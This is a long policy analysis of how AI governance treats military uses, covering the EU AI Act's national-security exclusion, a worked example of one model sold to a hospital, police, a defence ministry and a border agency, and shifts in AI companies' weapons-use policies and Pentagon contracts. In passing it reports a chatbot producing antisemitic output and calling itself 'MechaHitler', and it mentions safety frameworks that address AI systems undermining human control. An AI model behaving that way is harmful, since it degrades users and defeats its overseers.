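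A better example, from outside AI, is the Montreux Document, a non-binding text on private military and security companies that Switzerland and the ICRC persuaded 17 states to adopt in 2008. It led to an industry code of conduct in 2010 and then to an American technical standard, which the Pentagon wrote into its contracts with security firms working abroad. Firms that wanted those contracts had to meet the standard, so rules that began as voluntary became binding on them. The document was not the only cause. Guards from the American company Blackwater had killed 17 civilians in Baghdad in 2007, and Congress had pressed the Pentagon to act.

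A defence ministry could use its contracts to require AI suppliers to meet the Political Declaration's conditions on testing, documentation and defined uses. These requirements would also cover decision-support software, which a CCW protocol might not. But this depends on the ministry wanting them. The United States wrote the declaration, but the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause adds none of the declaration's conditions to its AI contracts.

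## What does governance lose when military uses are left out?

How much governance loses depends on what the duties would have achieved had they applied to military uses. The EU AI Act is the best test case because it is binding and its duties are the most detailed.

### One model, four users

Suppose a European company trains a general-purpose model that handles text and images. It sells a system built on the model to a hospital, a police force and a defence ministry. The ministry adapts the system and later passes its version to a border agency.

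Much of the Act has yet to take effect. Most of its prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and makers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025. The duties on high-risk systems matter most in this example, and most of them were due in August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for recruitment, policing and border control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The law firm Cooley says the main reason was that technical standards were late.

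If a high-risk system is already on the market when the duties start, they apply to it only after a significant change in its design. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Cooley lists 2030 as the deadline for public-sector systems in general, but the date appears in the paragraph on systems already on the market, so a police force that buys a new system in 2028 probably can't rely on it.

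| User and use | Does Article 2(3) take it outside the Act? | Main duties in December 2026 | Still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, ranking emergency patients | No | Prohibitions, basic transparency | High-risk duties, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Police, judging the reliability of evidence | No | Prohibitions, basic transparency | High-risk duties, from December 2027 |
| Defence ministry, spotting threats | Yes | None | None |
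| Border agency, screening travellers | No, unless the purpose is exclusively national security | Prohibitions, basic transparency | High-risk duties, from December 2027 |

The hospital's duties depend on how it uses the system. Summarising discharge letters involves hardly any. Deciding which emergency patients to treat first is a high-risk use, so a "provider" must manage risks, document the design and the data, test accuracy and make human oversight possible. The hospital itself may be the provider. According to a footnote in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties.

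Under *Article 27* of the Act, a public hospital must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before it first uses the system. The assessment must describe how, how often and for how long the hospital will use the system, which groups this will probably affect, and what harm they might suffer. It must also explain how staff will oversee the system and what the hospital will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The hospital then sends the results to the market surveillance authority. Private bodies that provide public services have the same duty, and *Recital 96* lists health care among those services.

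The police have similar duties, with concessions for secrecy, and some prohibitions already apply to them. They may not predict that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of that person's character, and they may use live face recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. According to the Commission's guidelines, a prohibition binds the user of a system whether or not the supplier's terms also forbid the use. For the defence ministry, the supplier's terms may be the only such prohibition.

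The exclusion in Article 2(3) doesn't cover the police, because their purpose is law enforcement or public security. Under the guidelines, an intelligence agency using the same face-recognition system to gather intelligence would be outside the Act, even if a private contractor operated the system for it. The EU's Court of Justice has defined national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including against terrorism. It has held that road safety and the administration of justice don't qualify. Vogiatzoglou explains that the Court separates threats to national security from threats to public security largely by how serious and specific they are. A company can't apply that test when it puts a product on the market, because the threat may not exist yet.

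The ministry retrains the system on drone footage and intercepted messages to flag people and vehicles that may be a threat. The Act doesn't apply to this use because it is exclusively military. The supplier must still make the shared system comply, because it also sold it to the hospital and the police. It would have no duties under the Act for a separate version built only for the ministry. It would probably still have duties for the underlying model, since the exclusion refers to systems and the company also sells the model to civilians.

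The border agency uses the ministry's version to pick out travellers for questioning. Under Recital 24 of the EU AI Act, this new use brings the system within the Act, so the agency must ensure that the system complies. The Commission's guidelines add that the agency must verify compliance before it starts using the system.

From December 2027, the provider of a system that screens travellers will need to document where its training data came from and how well the data represents the people it screens. This may be very difficult if the system was first developed for military use, because the defence ministry may have classified that information and Recital 24 gives it no duty to help. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) quotes Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi, who argues that a check at this stage comes too late because regulators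 can no longer fully examine how the developers collected the data or what they assumed.

If the transfer happened early enough for the agency to put the system into service before December 2027, and the agency didn't change the design significantly, it would apparently have until August 2030 to comply with the Act's duties on testing and documentation. Data protection law and the Act's prohibitions would apply in the meantime.

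A government could also classify the screening as national security. Vogiatzoglou reports that civil society groups fear this will happen, particularly in border management, and adds that member states have no shared definition of national security. Frontex, the EU's border agency, doesn't have this option, because the Commission's guidelines place its activities within the Act. A national border guard and a Frontex officer at the same crossing could therefore use the same software under different rules. But the guidelines are not binding, and no court has ruled on the question.

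Recital 24 also mentions humanitarian purposes, which partly answers ECNL's question about soldiers who use face recognition on missions abroad. The Act would apparently cover a humanitarian mission, but it is unclear whether it would cover peacekeeping.

### Six functions and their military equivalents

| Function | Civilian duty under the Act | Closest defence equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Prior risk assessment | Risk management by the provider; rights assessment by public bodies | JSP 936 in the UK; weapons reviews; senior approval of US autonomous weapons |
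| Registration | Entry in an EU database, in a non-public section for police and border uses | No public register; yearly US reports to Congress on lethal autonomous weapons |
| Incident reporting | Provider reports serious incidents to an authority | Internal investigation; duty in JSP 936 to halt a system that is causing severe harm |
| Outside evaluation | Authorities can demand files and test systems | The ministry's own testers |
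| Individual remedy | Complaint to an authority; explanation of some decisions | "Avenues for redress" in the UK, with unpublished details; the courts |
| Public evidence | Public register entries; regulators' findings | Occasional summaries, such as the UK's 2025 report |

Governance probably loses least on prior risk assessment. Armed forces have good reasons to study a system before they depend on it, and JSP 936 requires much of what Article 27 does, including that the user identify the people affected and the harm they might suffer. The main difference is that a hospital must send its assessment to an outside authority, while a British project team's assessment stays within the ministry. Inside the EU, the Act doesn't require any defence ministry to write an assessment, so practice can differ between the 27 governments.

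Article 26 requires public authorities to check that a high-risk system is listed in the EU database before they use it, and bars them from using one that is missing. The database's public section also lets a journalist or a patients' group discover that a hospital is using such a system. Police and border agencies already avoid most of that publicity, because Article 49, as reprinted by SpringLex (2024), puts their entries in a secure section with less information. A defence ministry has no duty to make even a secret entry, so no outside authority can use the database to count how many systems it runs or see which suppliers it shares with the police.

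The loss of incident reports is more serious, in part because it affects civilians who use the same product. Under the Act, a provider must report a death or other serious incident to the authorities, normally within 15 days. Armed forces also investigate accidents, often very thoroughly in the case of air crashes. But if the ministry found that its system mistook children for adults in thermal images, the Act would not require it to warn a police force whose drones used the same model. Makers of the most capable models have a separate duty to track and report serious incidents. That duty could arguably cover an incident in military use, but a supplier may be unable to see what happens on a classified network.

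The civilian rules require less outside evaluation than they seem to. Providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own compliance, and the hospital's triage tool needs an independent laboratory's approval only if it also counts as certain kinds of medical device. The exclusion mainly removes the power of outsiders to check a system afterwards. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can also request the files on a civilian system, now through the market authority under the July 2026 amendments. None of these bodies can use the Act to demand the files on the ministry's targeting software. The lawyer Emanuele Gambula, whom Besliu also interviewed, disputes that military AI lacks governance and describes defence procurement and certification standards as "de facto mandatory". A ministry can indeed refuse to pay for a system that fails its tests, but it both sets the standard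 and needs the product, so it may be tempted to accept a weak result.

Individual remedies matter far more for the people a ministry employs or monitors than for those it attacks. A right to an explanation could help a recruit whom the software rejected or a resident whom it flagged as a threat, but not someone killed by a missile. The recruit and the resident still have other routes. Data protection law applies in many of these cases, and Vogiatzoglou notes that EU states remain liable under the European Convention on Human Rights if their AI violates it. But to use most of these routes, people must first know that AI was involved, and the exclusion makes that harder to find out.

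The other losses lead to a loss of public evidence. When lawmakers next revise the rules, a regulator that has received a hundred incident reports about triage software will know which failures are common. Diplomats still arguing about "human judgment" in Geneva have no comparable record of how often officers catch a machine's mistakes.

### Do military systems move into policing?

Critics often argue that systems built in secret for armies will later be used on city streets. Ajanovic told Besliu that police and other bodies routinely monitor street activists with surveillance tools built to detect terrorism, though Besliu's article doesn't give a specific case. It does discuss two face-recognition firms. Clearview AI reportedly works closely with ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, and Corsight with the Israeli military. Unit 8200, part of Israeli military intelligence, used Corsight's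 software alongside Google Photos to help identify potential targets. Corsight claims its software can recognise people when less than half of the face is visible.

These examples show that the same companies and methods serve both military and civilian customers. They don't show a military system entering civilian life, because both firms sell commercial products. If anything, Google Photos went the other way, from a consumer product to a tool for military intelligence.

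Palantir's Gotham is a better example of an intelligence product that reached ordinary policing. The CIA's venture fund was an early investor in Palantir, and Gotham's first users were intelligence agencies and the military. The software combines separate databases and finds links between people, though not everything it does is AI in the current sense. Police in the German state of Hesse began using a version of it in 2017. In February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the state laws allowing such automated analysis in Hesse and Hamburg were unconstitutional because their conditions for using it were far too loose. The remedy came from a constitutional right to privacy, before the AI Act was adopted.

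Similarly, police in Baltimore tested aircraft in 2020 that photographed most of the city, using a camera system developed from one that American forces had used in Iraq. A federal appeals court held in 2021 that the programme probably violated the Constitution. Analysts did most of the tracking by eye, so this case, too, is more about surveillance than AI.

In both cases, the courts acted only after the police had started or planned to use the technology. That supports the critics' complaint about timing. It also shows that civilian law can be applied to a system when it moves from military to civilian use, at least if the public learns about it and someone sues.

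The evidence on border control in Europe is mostly about possible uses of AI. Statewatch lists some that studies for EU institutions have considered, such as detecting "irregular travelling patterns" and assigning asylum seekers to detention centres, but says that, to the best of its knowledge, nobody currently uses AI for these purposes. These uses are also civilian, so the Act would cover them whether or not the software had military origins.

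Besliu points to EU defence research as a possible source of future transfers. The European Defence Fund supports FaRADAI, an €18 million project on AI for military settings with little data, and EU-GUARDIAN, a €13.5 million project on managing cyber incidents in military networks. Companies involved in both also sell to civilian customers. One of them, HENSOLDT, told Besliu that customers had not used its mission computers or military sensors for civilian purposes. The Commission confirmed that the fund's role ends with research and development, and no other EU institution follows the systems once a project ends. European transfers may therefore be undocumented because they are rare, or because nobody is in a position to record them.

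### How civilian rules reach defence anyway

Civilian AI rules also affect defence, despite the exclusion. Cheverton (2025) calls the boundaries of such carve-outs "porous" in *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, a paper for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. She warns defence officials that relying on the carve-outs will probably be "ineffective at best". Primer, an AI company with defence and intelligence customers, sponsored the paper, though the Atlantic Council says donors do not determine its conclusions.

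Cheverton identifies several ways this can happen. General-purpose models come from a few large companies, so a rule that changes how those companies build models also changes what an army can buy. Limits on police surveillance shrink the market for surveillance tools, which can raise the price of similar tools for intelligence agencies. Privacy and copyright law can restrict the data available for training. The law of armed conflict governs military operations, but a court could apply civil law to a ministry's liability outside them, for example in a contract dispute.

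In the worked example, some of this would benefit the ministry, which receives a system the supplier has already documented for the hospital and the police. Cheverton herself recommends that armed forces align with civilian technical standards and adopt civilian risk-assessment tools, since this would save money and help systems work together. Her example is aviation, where military and civilian aircraft may share airspace and the operators of each need to know how the other's AI behaves.

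She is more worried about registers. A government could easily leave military systems out of a register, but it might still describe the commercial or open-source models they are built on, which could help a hostile intelligence service. Supporters of regulation could argue from this that an exclusion doesn't guarantee secrecy once an army buys a commercial model.

How much of this happens will depend on suppliers. Vogiatzoglou expects many of them to find it unprofitable to build a separate, non-compliant system for national security agencies, which often lack the money or skill to build their own. If she is right, suppliers will sell the same compliant product to everyone. That seems plausible for a small firm selling document software, but a large defence contract could easily pay for a separate version, and a buyer that wants fewer restrictions has a reason to ask for one. Neither author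 measures how suppliers have behaved so far. They reason mostly from the wording of laws and the structure of the market, so the effects they describe are still predictions.

Even where such effects occur, they concern how a supplier builds a product, so they can't replace duties on the user. The ministry isn't obliged to assess who might suffer from a system, register its use or answer complaints just because the system is well documented.

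### Which costs have already appeared?

The clearest demonstrated loss is evidence, because the UN's scientific panel had to leave military AI out of its first report. Legal duties also differ. The EU AI Act will require a public hospital to assess how a triage tool affects patients' rights, but it does not require this of a defence ministry that buys the same product to find targets.

Any harm from this difference is still a prediction. None of the works discussed here identifies a person whom the AI Act would have protected if it had covered armed forces. No such case could yet exist for the high-risk duties, since they don't protect even hospital patients or job applicants until December 2027. The forecasts that governments will stretch "national security" to cover borders, or that untested military software will reach police forces, are reasonable but unproven under the Act.

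The civilian side of the comparison is also partly a prediction. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that, a year after the prohibitions took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement action. Companies may be obeying the prohibitions, but enforcement has barely begun, so it would be premature to compare unregulated armies with a well-policed civilian market.

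The lack of documented harm is also weaker evidence of safety than it would be in medicine or banking. The exclusion removes the register and the incident reports that would reveal a problem, and military secrecy hides much of the remaining evidence. The missing reports therefore can't count as evidence of either harm or safety.

### The case that the exclusion is worth its cost

Defenders of the exclusion can argue that governments might have refused to sign AI treaties that covered their armies. Civilians could then have lost the protection of those treaties. A military clause would probably have done little for people in war zones anyway, because a ministry that breaks a rule can usually classify the evidence. On this view, the drafters gave up duties that would have been hard to enforce so that they could secure others that courts and regulators can uphold.

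This argument works best for texts that need each government's consent, such as the Council of Europe's convention. It is weaker for the AI Act, because the Act's main legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, allows a qualified majority to pass a law. A large group of governments could have blocked a narrower exclusion, but one or two could not, and the public record doesn't show how many objected.

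A defender of the exclusion can also argue that covering armies would have weakened the rules for everyone else. The best evidence is the police, who stayed within the Act and were then given a non-public register, looser rules on testing and other exceptions. Vogiatzoglou already considers the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and transparency "very basic". Pressure from civilian industry and governments was enough to delay the high-risk duties by up to 16 months. If 27 defence ministries had also demanded changes, lawmakers might have settled for duties loose enough to suit a military targeting cell, and the same duties would have applied to hospitals.

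But the police example also supports the critics. Lawmakers mostly confined the concessions to policing, migration and border control, and did not make the hospital's database entry secret as well. They could have written a separate chapter for armed forces in the same way. That chapter might not have stayed separate under political pressure, because defence ministries have more influence than police forces, so the precedent is far from conclusive.

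Specialised rules can also be stricter than general ones. The US Army's drone from the earlier example needs approval from senior officials twice, while the provider of a hospital's triage tool may be able to assess its own work. The EU's 2021 regulation on the European Defence Fund bars funding for lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control over decisions to strike people, which is more specific than any rule in the AI Act. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers also came from weapons specialists, and a product safety regulator would have been unlikely to propose it.

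Almost all these examples concern weapons. The specialised rules for decision-support systems range from JSP 936 in Britain to broad principles in the United States, and a ministry can often waive its own requirements. The argument that specialised rules are better is therefore convincing where such rules exist, but much less convincing for software that proposes targets to an officer.

Another, less familiar argument for the exclusion, which some opponents of military AI might share, is that it at least prevents a safety label from giving targeting software respectability it hasn't earned. If a civilian regulator approved such software, the manufacturer could advertise it as compliant with Europe's AI law, although the regulator had checked its documentation and accuracy and not whether anyone should use it to kill people. Officials who normally inspect recruitment tools and toys may lack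 the expertise to do more.

Finally, delay can be deadly in defence, as it rarely is in recruitment. If a European army needed software to stop a new kind of attack drone, and compliance work delayed it by three months, soldiers and civilians might die in the meantime. Cheverton raises the general concern that civilian regulation could limit military capability, but her summary gives no estimate of the delay or the lives at stake. An emergency exception could also cover urgent cases without exempting everything else.

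These arguments give good reasons to keep civilian inspectors away from targeting decisions and to write separate rules for weapons. They give much less reason to exempt a defence ministry's recruitment software, or to let the ministry not report a fault in a model that hospitals also use. A confidential duty to report such faults to the supplier would not reveal targets and would be unlikely to make a government reject a treaty.

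## How did AI companies' bans on weapons work change?

Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI deleted a ban on military use, Google deleted its promise not to build AI for weapons, and Anthropic and Meta began exempting governments from bans they otherwise kept. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, never had a general ban. The companies' bans and promises mattered because few other texts forbid lawful military uses.

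| Company | Earlier rule | Later rule | Date of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" | No developing or using weapons; nothing on armed forces as such | January 2024 |
| Anthropic | No designing or using weapons, no "battlefield management", no exemptions | Bans kept for ordinary customers; governments can negotiate their own terms | June 2024 |
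| Meta | Llama models not for "military" or "warfare" uses | Same text, but US agencies and their contractors are exempt | November 2024 |
| Google | No weapons, and no surveillance that violates international norms | No list of excluded uses; a general promise of human oversight and respect for international law | February 2025 |
| xAI | No general ban on military use or conventional weapons | Terms of January 2025 name only weapons of mass destruction | None |

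### Project Maven and Google's 2018 list

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to bring machine learning into military intelligence. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, was worried about China's progress in military AI. Maven's early software picked out objects in drone footage so that analysts didn't have to watch all of it. Google supplied some of the AI under a contract worth roughly $9 million.

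Thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the contract in April 2018, and dozens resigned the next month (Kelleher, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). Google decided not to renew the contract, and Palantir later took over the work.

Days after that decision, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the company's *AI Principles*, which included a list of applications it would not pursue. The list ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. It also ruled out surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and any technology whose purpose went against international law and human rights. Google would go ahead with technologies likely to cause "overall harm" only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

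This promise was narrower than the blanket ban on weapons and surveillance work that news reports often described. It didn't rule out surveillance that violates no accepted norm or military software whose principal purpose isn't to cause injury, and both are common. Pichai said Google would keep working with the military in areas such as veterans' health care and search and rescue. He didn't specify how anyone would hold the company to the principles, as CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out.

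It isn't clear that the list would have ruled out Maven. Google could have argued that the principal purpose of labelling trucks in a video is to save analysts' time, and critics could have answered that the analysts were looking for targets to bomb. The critics' reading is much easier to defend now that Maven combines satellite images, intercepted signals and other data, marks possible targets on a screen, and can pass a person's decision to fire directly to a weapon. According to press reports, its output reached up to 5,000 targets a day after language models were added, compared with fewer than 100 before Maven. A supplier that applied the "principal purpose" test in 2017 would have had to repeat it several times as Maven changed, but Google's text did not require this.

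Google was moving back towards defence work well before it changed its weapons ban. In December 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Cloud storage is compatible with a ban on building weapons, so Google didn't have to amend the ban.

### What Google put in its place

Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. When AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson pointed to a blog post that didn't mention the old promises, according to Fortune (2025). In the post, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, referred to a "global competition" for AI leadership in "an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape" (quoted in Quartz) and argued that democracies should lead. They wrote that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that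 "supports national security".

In its new principles, Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Senator Edward Markey objected in his *Letter to Google on AI Principles revisions* that the language was vague. His objection was fair, because employees could check a specific project against the old list of banned uses, whereas almost any project can pass under the new wording if someone supervises it.

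In Google's defence, the new text gives some guidance on how to do military work, which the old one didn't, and Google was by then going to do some of that work anyway. But "appropriate" human oversight is about as flexible as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", and nobody outside Google can check whether Google provides it. Ten months later, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil with Google's Gemini as its first model.

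### OpenAI, Meta and xAI

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activities with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The news site The Intercept noticed within two days that both phrases were gone. The new policy prohibited users from harming themselves or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example. OpenAI said that it wanted rules that were easier to remember, and that some national security work fitted its mission, such as helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, develop cybersecurity tools.

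That explanation is partly reasonable, because a ban on "military and warfare" stops an army's doctors from using AI to summarise medical notes, which few people want to prohibit. But the deletion also affected a lot of work between medical notes and weapons, such as analysing intercepted messages for an army. The old policy prohibited customers from using OpenAI's models for this, while the new one leaves OpenAI to decide whether the analysis counts as harming others. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who specialises in AI safety, told The Intercept that the old wording was clear and that the new one emphasised flexibility and legality.

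That December, OpenAI agreed to work with the arms company Anduril on defences against drones. The software helps to detect and assess incoming drones so that operators can shoot them down. OpenAI considered this consistent with its policy because the purpose was to protect people, but software that helps to aim at a drone still seems connected to using a weapon.

The wording of OpenAI's October 2025 policy is stricter. It forbids "weapons development, procurement, or use", as well as national security and intelligence uses that OpenAI hasn't reviewed and approved. The policy doesn't describe what OpenAI will refuse to approve.

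Meta's case is different because anyone can download its Llama models. Meta can't cut off someone who already has a copy, so its usage policy works only if users choose to obey the licence or fear a lawsuit. On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military chatbot from an older Llama model. Meta said the use was unauthorised. Three days later, Meta announced that US defence and national security agencies, and contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir, could use Llama. It soon extended the exemption to Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, and in 2025 to several other allies and NATO.

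The Chinese chatbot is the best argument for Meta's decision, because it showed that the ban restrained armies that respect American licences but not the one Meta least wanted to help. Meta had probably planned the announcement before the Reuters story, though, since it already had more than a dozen partners. The ban remains in the licence for everyone else, so a humanitarian organisation that clears mines in a country without an exemption might have to ask whether its work counts as "military".

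xAI's terms of January 2025 tell users to obey the law and not to seriously harm people, and they name biological and chemical weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. Rifles, missiles and armed forces don't appear. When xAI began selling to the Pentagon in July 2025, it had no earlier promise to break. Its record is the most consistent of the five companies, but only because its starting point was the weakest.

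### Anthropic's two sets of rules

Anthropic's rules for ordinary customers became more detailed over the same years in which its rules for the US government became looser.

| Date | Ordinary customers | US defence and intelligence customers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | May not design, market, help distribute or "utilize" weapons | Same rules |
| June 2024 | May not produce, modify, design, market or distribute weapons | Selected agencies may analyse foreign intelligence; the weapons ban still applies |
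| September 2025 | May not produce, modify, design or illegally acquire weapons | Separate terms |
| January 2026 | No change | The Pentagon's terms allow foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection; they bar mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |
| November 2026 | May not develop or operate targeting software, or arm drones, either | Anthropic may still agree separate terms |

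Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) had no exception for governments. It also banned "battlefield management applications", which it listed with facial recognition and predictive policing in a paragraph about covert tracking. Read literally, the policy allowed armies to use Anthropic's models for little beyond office work.

The next version, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), dropped the word "utilize" from the weapons clause. This may have been a side effect of redrafting, since the ban on battlefield management stayed. A far more important change was a new paragraph that allows Anthropic to agree on different restrictions with "certain governmental customers" if, "in Anthropic's judgment", those restrictions and the safeguards are adequate. The paragraph names no country and sets no outer limit on how far the restrictions can differ, although a separate policy controls where Anthropic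 sells its models.

Anthropic used this power almost immediately. It explained in *Expanding access to Claude for government* that selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as uncovering sabotage campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. It presented these warnings as a chance for diplomacy to prevent a conflict. Anthropic kept its bans on disinformation, censorship, "malicious cyber operations" and the design or use of weapons.

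In November 2024 Anthropic announced a partnership with Palantir and Amazon's cloud business to offer Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies on classified systems. Anthropic later introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers designed to refuse less often when handling classified material. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov through Anthropic's partners since March 2025, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's ruling in Anthropic's case against the government.

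According to the same ruling, the Pentagon's terms allowed offensive cyber operations by January 2026, although Anthropic had kept its ban on malicious ones in 2024. The company could argue that a lawful operation by a democratic government isn't malicious, but a reader of the 2024 announcement would probably not have guessed that hacking an enemy's network was acceptable.

Both of the remaining limits are narrow. The surveillance limit protects only Americans. The other limit covers lethal *autonomous* warfare, which leaves out decision-support systems. The Washington Post reported that Maven was running on Claude in the 2026 war with Iran, when it helped suggest and prioritise targets, and that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A company with one of the stricter weapons policies therefore had its model in the project that Google's staff had forced their employer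 to leave. If officers approved the strikes, this use was apparently within the company's terms.

Just before the war, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had never objected to a particular military operation. But it refused to drop the last two limits, which led to the court case.

### What ordinary customers still may not do

Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* (2026) for ordinary customers took effect on 12 November 2026. It forbids them to "develop, produce, modify, design, or test weapons". They also may not develop or operate software for using weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement", or put weapons on drones or vehicles. A separate clause against tracking people without their consent still lists battlefield management as an example. In its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), Anthropic describes most of the changes as clarifications and says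 some respond to misuse it had seen over the past year, including in weapons development.

The ban depends on the use, not the customer's trade. An arms manufacturer can use Claude to write job advertisements, but a start-up with an ordinary account can't use it to write fire-control code, even if the buyer is the US Army, which could negotiate permission for itself. The policy also isn't neutral about armed forces, as it has forbidden users to interfere with military bases since 2024.

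Anthropic has also made its policy easier to enforce. It can now act when it suspects a violation, whereas the 2025 version required it to have learned of one (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*). This applies to customers whose activity Anthropic can monitor, and it can see much less of the Pentagon's use.

Google's policy for users of its generative models has no general weapons clause. The December 2024 version forbids using the models to help with illegal activities or to track people without their consent, and it lets Google make exceptions where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm.

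### Why safety frameworks don't fill the gap

On the day Google deleted its weapons pledge, it published an update to its Frontier Safety Framework, but the update did not replace the pledge. According to Neowin's *Google no longer promises to refrain from using AI in military weaponry*, the update dealt with the theft of models, the misuse of dangerous capabilities, and the risk that an AI system might deliberately undermine human control. None of these covers an army using a model in the way that the model's developer and the army's government intend.

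The other frameworks have a similar focus. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A targeting error that killed 40 wedding guests would be far below that threshold. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes the company's Responsible Scaling Policy as a way to manage potential catastrophic risks, and the summary doesn't mention military use.

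States appear in these documents mainly as adversaries that might steal a model or use one to strengthen a weapons programme. Anthropic's 2025 framework, for example, had a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately well-resourced state to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it didn't exempt friendly states. But the frameworks don't require a company to assess how its own government's forces will use a model in ordinary operations. Anthropic's framework also allowed the company to give "trusted users", for which a defence ministry is an obvious candidate, a version with fewer safeguards if other controls, such as vetting, were equally effective.

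Anthropic once used its framework to limit government work. Its 2024 exceptions for intelligence agencies applied only to models at "AI Safety Level 2", the level for models without seriously dangerous capabilities. The restriction probably didn't last, because Anthropic has released its strongest models under the next level up since May 2025, and the Pentagon is unlikely to have accepted only the older ones.

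The frameworks are still somewhat useful to military users. Any customer benefits from tests for deception or resistance to human control, and an army has more reason than most to care about the results. But the frameworks don't measure how often a model confuses an ambulance with a troop carrier, or how many of its mistakes a tired officer will catch.

### Why did the companies change their minds?

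Critics usually say the companies changed their policies for money. By July 2025 the Pentagon had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That is a tiny sum for Google, whose parent company took in about $350 billion in 2024. Anthropic's sales were running at about $5 billion a year by August 2025, so an agreement worth at most $100 million a year was welcome but not vital. Money is a more plausible motive if the companies were also seeking a share of the much larger market for cloud services and government software. Google's share of the $9 billion cloud contract suggests that Google was.

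The closest Google came to giving a reason was competition with China, which Meta also cited. The argument is serious because a company's refusal doesn't stop a rival army from using AI, as the Llama chatbot demonstrated. But it doesn't explain the timing very well. The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 because it feared China, and Google knew this when it wrote its ban the following year. Either the companies came to believe that the race was closer, or they found the argument more convincing once they had other reasons to accept it.

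The war in Ukraine may have been one of those reasons. It made drones and software central to the defence of a democracy under attack, a more sympathetic case than the American drone campaigns that Google's staff had in mind in 2018. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) describes partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine as vital to defending democracy. But there is little direct evidence that the war changed any particular clause, and OpenAI's deletion came nearly two years after the invasion.

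Political pressure from President Trump can explain only some of the changes. OpenAI and Anthropic changed their policies under President Biden, and Meta announced its exemption the day before the 2024 election, so Trump can't have caused those changes, though Meta may have been preparing for either result. Google dropped its list two weeks after Pichai attended Trump's inauguration, and many people inferred a connection. Pressure explains the later period much better. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions, and according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company agreed to give up most of them.

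The companies say they now see military work as part of defending democracy. Amodei wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies. There is some evidence that sales were not Anthropic's only motive, because a company interested only in sales would have given up the last two limits as well. Google and OpenAI faced no comparable test when they changed their policies, because their stated beliefs and their commercial interests both favored military work.

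Employees' loss of influence was another cause, and it gets too little attention. Google's 2018 list was largely a concession to its staff, whom it needed and who could easily find other jobs. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after protests against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with Israel that it shares with Amazon, and it kept the contract. Anyone relying on the 2018 principles might have taken that as a warning, ten months before Google removed the list.

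## What do the Pentagon contracts allow, and can a supplier check compliance?

The Pentagon's 2026 agreements for classified networks let it use commercial AI models for any lawful purpose. The known limits, on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, mostly repeat existing law or the Pentagon's own policy. Suppliers have few ways to check whether the Pentagon follows them. OpenAI says it can verify compliance because it runs its own safety software and has staff working alongside the military. Outsiders can't confirm this because the Pentagon blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section when it released the contract.

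### The July 2025 awards

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which software carries out a series of steps on its own. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon didn't specify the missions. The Pentagon also didn't fully answer DefenseScoop's question about whether and how it had vetted the four models. The question was reasonable because xAI's chatbot Grok had recently made antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler" after an update.

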